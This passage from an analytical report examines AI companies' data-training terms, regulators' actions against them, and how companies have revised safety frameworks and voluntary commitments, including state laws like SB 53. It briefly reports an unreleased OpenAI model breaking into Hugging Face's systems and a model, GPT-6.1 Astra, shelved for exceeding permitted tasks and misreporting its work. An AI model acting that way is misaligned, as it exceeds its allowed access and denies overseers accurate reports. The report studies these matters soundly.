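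Meta then paused the terms everywhere, probably in part because of the court's order and the wider protests. Timing mattered in the Norwegian case. The publishers sued before the terms took effect, so a temporary order stopped Meta from collecting their pages under those terms. Suspending training a year after it began could not have protected people in the same way.

### What the actions achieved

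| Action | Delay to training or new terms | What people gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Service unavailable for about four weeks | More information and an objection form | Training continued; later fine annulled |
| Ireland and X, 2024 | None for other posts | X gave up some posts from 2024 | Court case dropped; inquiry opened |
| Ireland and Meta, 2024–2025 | 11 months | Simpler form, longer notice and better filters | Training went ahead |
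| UK and LinkedIn, 2024–2025 | About 13 months | Notice and a switch before training resumed | Training went ahead |
| Brazil and Meta, 2024 | 59 days | Notices, a simpler form and protection for under-18s | Training allowed again for adults |
| Norway and Meta, 2026 | Until a final ruling | Websites protected from the new terms | Terms paused worldwide |

Delay mattered because it let people object before a model was trained on their data. Meta's 11-month pause gave Europeans the chance to keep old posts out of the first round of training, but it helped only those who heard about the plan.

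The objection forms have lasted longest. Meta still offered Europeans its form in October 2026. Excluding data has also worked where regulators could easily define the data to exclude, such as posts from a particular period or children's accounts. None of the actions in the table made a company switch to opt-in.

The possibility of losing access to a market has had more immediate effects than the threat of fines. OpenAI, for example, met Italy's main demands within a month. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to European Data Protection Board figures cited by PPC Land. That figure covers every kind of case, many of them minor, but AI companies have little reason so far to think they are more likely to be fined.

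None of these regulators or courts has made a company remove people's data from a trained chatbot. The closest case is from 2021, when South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for training its chatbot Lee Luda on private messages. About 600,000 people had submitted the messages to the company's other apps, including one that analysed relationships. Scatter Lab pointed to a line in its privacy policy about developing new services, but the regulator found that this was not valid consent to train a chatbot. Before the fine, the company had promised to destroy both the chatbot's database and the model.

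## What do data terms tell us about other commitments by AI companies?

AI companies also promise to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Outsiders can rarely check these promises, but a company's record on data is fairly good evidence that it will openly rewrite a promise that has become burdensome. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so with their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they handle the most serious risks from their models. The record is a poorer guide to whether a company will hold back a model it considers unsafe, as both companies did in late 2026.

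### How far the comparison holds

AI companies set their data terms and make their other commitments under the same competitive pressure. GitHub defended training on individuals' sessions partly by pointing to rivals with similar terms. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development, blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Companies can also rewrite both their data terms and their other commitments without anyone else's agreement.

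But data terms are contracts with millions of people, who see the changes and sometimes complain or leave. A safety framework matters most on the few occasions each year when a company decides whether to train or release a new model. Following the framework might then cost the company months of sales, far more than it loses when one user opts out of training.

Safety commitments and data terms also have different decision-makers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The separation is only partial, because the chief executive is also responsible for the products that collect people's data.

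### Five features of a promise

A promise is more likely to hold if it has legal force, someone can object to changes, outsiders can check it, the company gives up little by keeping it, and the company must give notice before changing it. The table compares three promises on these features: Anthropic's consumer terms; its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026); and the pledge in OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to honour a shared signal that websites can use to refuse AI training.

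| | Data term: Claude, individuals | Safety framework: Anthropic | Public pledge: OpenAI, websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Contract with capped liability | Voluntary, though state law covers related documents | Voluntary |
| Who can object | Users, by opting out or leaving; regulators | The board, which must approve changes | Website owners, by blocking OpenAI's crawlers |
| Outside checking | Almost none for individuals | Yearly review of procedures; review of some risk reports | Owners can see crawlers' visits but not training |
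| Cost of keeping it | Less data for training | Possibly a long delay to a model | Fewer web pages for training |
| Notice of changes | No fixed period | None before the day a change takes effect | None promised |

The framework allows more outside checking than the data term, but the yearly review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its models are safe. A full outside review of a risk report is required only if the trust requests one, or if the report has major redactions and covers a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

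The public has much less recourse than Claude's users. A user who dislikes a new data term can opt out or close the account, but someone who worries that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon can't opt out of that risk and has no contract with Anthropic to enforce.

Version 3.4 of the framework took effect on the same day as Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy. News of the privacy policy came out more than two weeks ahead, but Anthropic had promised only to publish the framework's new text by the day it took effect.

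A safety framework also lacks an equivalent of the clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that protects data that predates a change in the terms. The company decides on each new model under whichever version of the framework is in force at the time.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies agreed, for example, to test models before release and protect the models' weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024.

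They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company got a point if its published documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it also had the least time.

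A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because the companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would score zero. The paper gives the average score for protecting weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Eleven companies scored zero and three scored 66.7%, so if the remaining two each met one of the three indicators, the average would be 16.7%.

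High scores can also mislead. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, so OpenAI got the point for advancing privacy although it trained on individuals' chats by default.

Companies scored best on commitments that also helped their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

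The scores also allow a rough test of whether data promises predict other conduct. Four of the companies whose promises not to train appear in the earlier table also signed the White House commitments:

- OpenAI and Microsoft have kept their promises to business customers, and both scored above 70%.
- Adobe's promise was still in force in 2025, but it scored only 36.7%.
- Anthropic scored 80.0%, then withdrew its promise to individuals eight months after the scoring period ended.

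This shows no clear pattern, although four companies are too few to rule one out.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their safety frameworks

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, or about one every 18 weeks. The table lists the main changes to that policy and to OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework.

| Revision | Weaker | Stronger |
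|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Up to six months of improvements between full tests, instead of three | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No longer limits releases to models of "medium risk" | Reports on safeguards; more detailed requirements for them |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more company insiders | No major addition |
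| Anthropic, February 2026 | No commitment to pause; stronger future security becomes a recommendation | Risk reports every three to six months; public safety goals |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Fewer staff must receive fully unredacted risk reports | Trust can request outside reviews; Anthropic must disclose redactions |

The biggest loss was Anthropic's pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research, but it acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

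Anthropic's old pause commitment was never as firm as it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company loosen its safeguards. In 2023 the footnote applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to cases where a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

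Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 version at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a commitment it won't follow, and they note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Their main reservation about the new reports is that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

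There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained a model the old text would have forbidden, so it is more accurate to say that Anthropic rewrote its commitment than that it broke it. But a commitment to pause is mainly useful when pausing would seriously disadvantage the company. If a company removes the commitment because that situation seems close, people who relied on it lose most of the protection they thought they had.

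The May 2025 change raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model, from the threats its security standard had to cover. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from many users getting around its safeguards. That may well be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because its analysis had improved or because it could not meet the original requirement.

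OpenAI's 2025 revision also allowed it to relax its release limits in response to competitors. The company had previously committed not to release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", but it would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar, Fortune (2025) reported. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly and first check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Some safety experts praised OpenAI for publishing the new version voluntarily, while others objected to the changes.

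Outsiders can also find it hard to tell who applies a framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic's pause commitment lasted 2.4 years, and OpenAI's "medium risk" limit lasted about 1.3 years. These figures can't be fairly compared with the withdrawal rate for data promises without a list of safety promises that includes those the companies have kept.

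### Commitments that were expensive to keep

OpenAI delayed some of its model training in 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. New monitoring required extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing used to run the models it monitored.

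On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the framework required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI could have avoided the extra work by deciding that the evidence was inconclusive.

Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected to use it in ChatGPT and Codex the following month. The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

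This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a product. It is weaker evidence that the company keeps published commitments, because outsiders had to take its word for what standard the model had to meet. That same day, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for documenting safety during training. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

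On November 30, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to develop better protections against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see a short delay as a disaster.

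Anthropic has also kept some smaller promises. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* declared the goal met on October 6, though this was the company's own assessment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, as it promised earlier that autumn.

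These cases show that a company's record on data terms is of limited use for predicting its other conduct. Someone who knew only that Anthropic had reversed its training default and then dropped its pause commitment would probably not have expected it to delay a model voluntarily.

### Promises to creators and websites

OpenAI's promises to people whose work is on the web are closer to data terms, because they concern what the company may train on. In May 2024 it announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and choose whether to allow training on them. VentureBeat reported that the tool was due in 2025, but OpenAI does not appear to have released it.

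OpenAI had said creators needed it because existing measures, such as letting websites block the company's crawler, were "incomplete solutions" for the many creators who don't control the sites where their work appears. An illustrator can block crawlers on her own site, for example, but not on a fan's blog that reposts her drawings.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI pledged to honour a common signal in websites' robots.txt files. A website owner could then refuse training by every participating company with one instruction, instead of writing a separate rule for each crawler. The signal grew out of work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. OpenAI called its support voluntary and aimed to implement the signal "in the coming months".

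This would save website owners work, and OpenAI would find it harder to quietly drop a signal that several companies are adopting than a tool of its own. But the signal has the same gap that OpenAI identified in 2024. The illustrator still depends on the fan to opt out for her, and she still can't opt a single drawing out everywhere it appears. OpenAI also did not say what it would do with pages it had collected before a site added the signal.

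In its announcement, OpenAI listed the crawler controls it already offers and did not mention Media Manager. Anthropic at least published a new text when it dropped its pause commitment. The creators who waited for Media Manager seem to have received no comparable notice, so they had no clear moment to object.

### When a safety framework becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers above the revenue threshold.

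New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Suppose a company's framework for California promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test to beat a rival to market. Before 2026, the company would have faced bad publicity and perhaps an FTC claim that it had deceived consumers. Now California can also sue it for failing to follow its own framework.

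The company could instead rewrite its framework so that only "major" models need the test. SB 53 specifies which subjects a framework must cover but largely leaves the company to choose its own standards. After a significant change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public might learn of the weaker rule after the model is on sale. Business customers get more warning under Anthropic's commercial terms, which normally promise 30 days' notice before a change.

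Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their more ambitious promises. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for AI. It kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, as a separate document. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. California's duty to follow a published framework clearly applies to the compliance documents, but whether it covers every promise in the voluntary ones is less clear. Similarly, OpenAI's consumer contract excludes its privacy policy.

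The law can restore a commitment that a company has dropped. OpenAI stopped tracking large-scale persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed "harmful manipulation" as a risk category, probably because the EU's code requires companies to assess it. OpenAI can't remove that category as freely as it removed persuasion from its own framework.

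### Rewriting a promise and breaking one

In the cases on record, companies have mostly announced changes to their data terms before acting on them, rather than breaking terms that still applied. Anthropic gave individuals about six weeks' notice before it started training on their data by default, and Atlassian gave its customers about four months. The clearest allegations of broken commitments concern older products. For example, Amazon allegedly kept transcripts of Alexa recordings that users had deleted.

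The law helps explain this, because the FTC's deception rule makes breaking a promise much riskier than replacing it. SB 53 works similarly for safety frameworks. A well-advised company that no longer wants to keep a promise will therefore usually change the text before it changes its conduct. If the same pattern holds for safety, revisions like Anthropic's in February 2026 should be more common than secret violations.

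That is less reassuring than it may seem, because outsiders can find a revision much more easily than a breach. The small number of known breaches could mean that companies rarely break their promises or that outsiders rarely find out.

Breaches of safety commitments may be somewhat easier to discover than breaches of data terms, because few people inside a company would notice that one user's opt-out had failed. An engineer who saw their employer skip a promised safety test could report it. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously, and SB 53 protects some employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.
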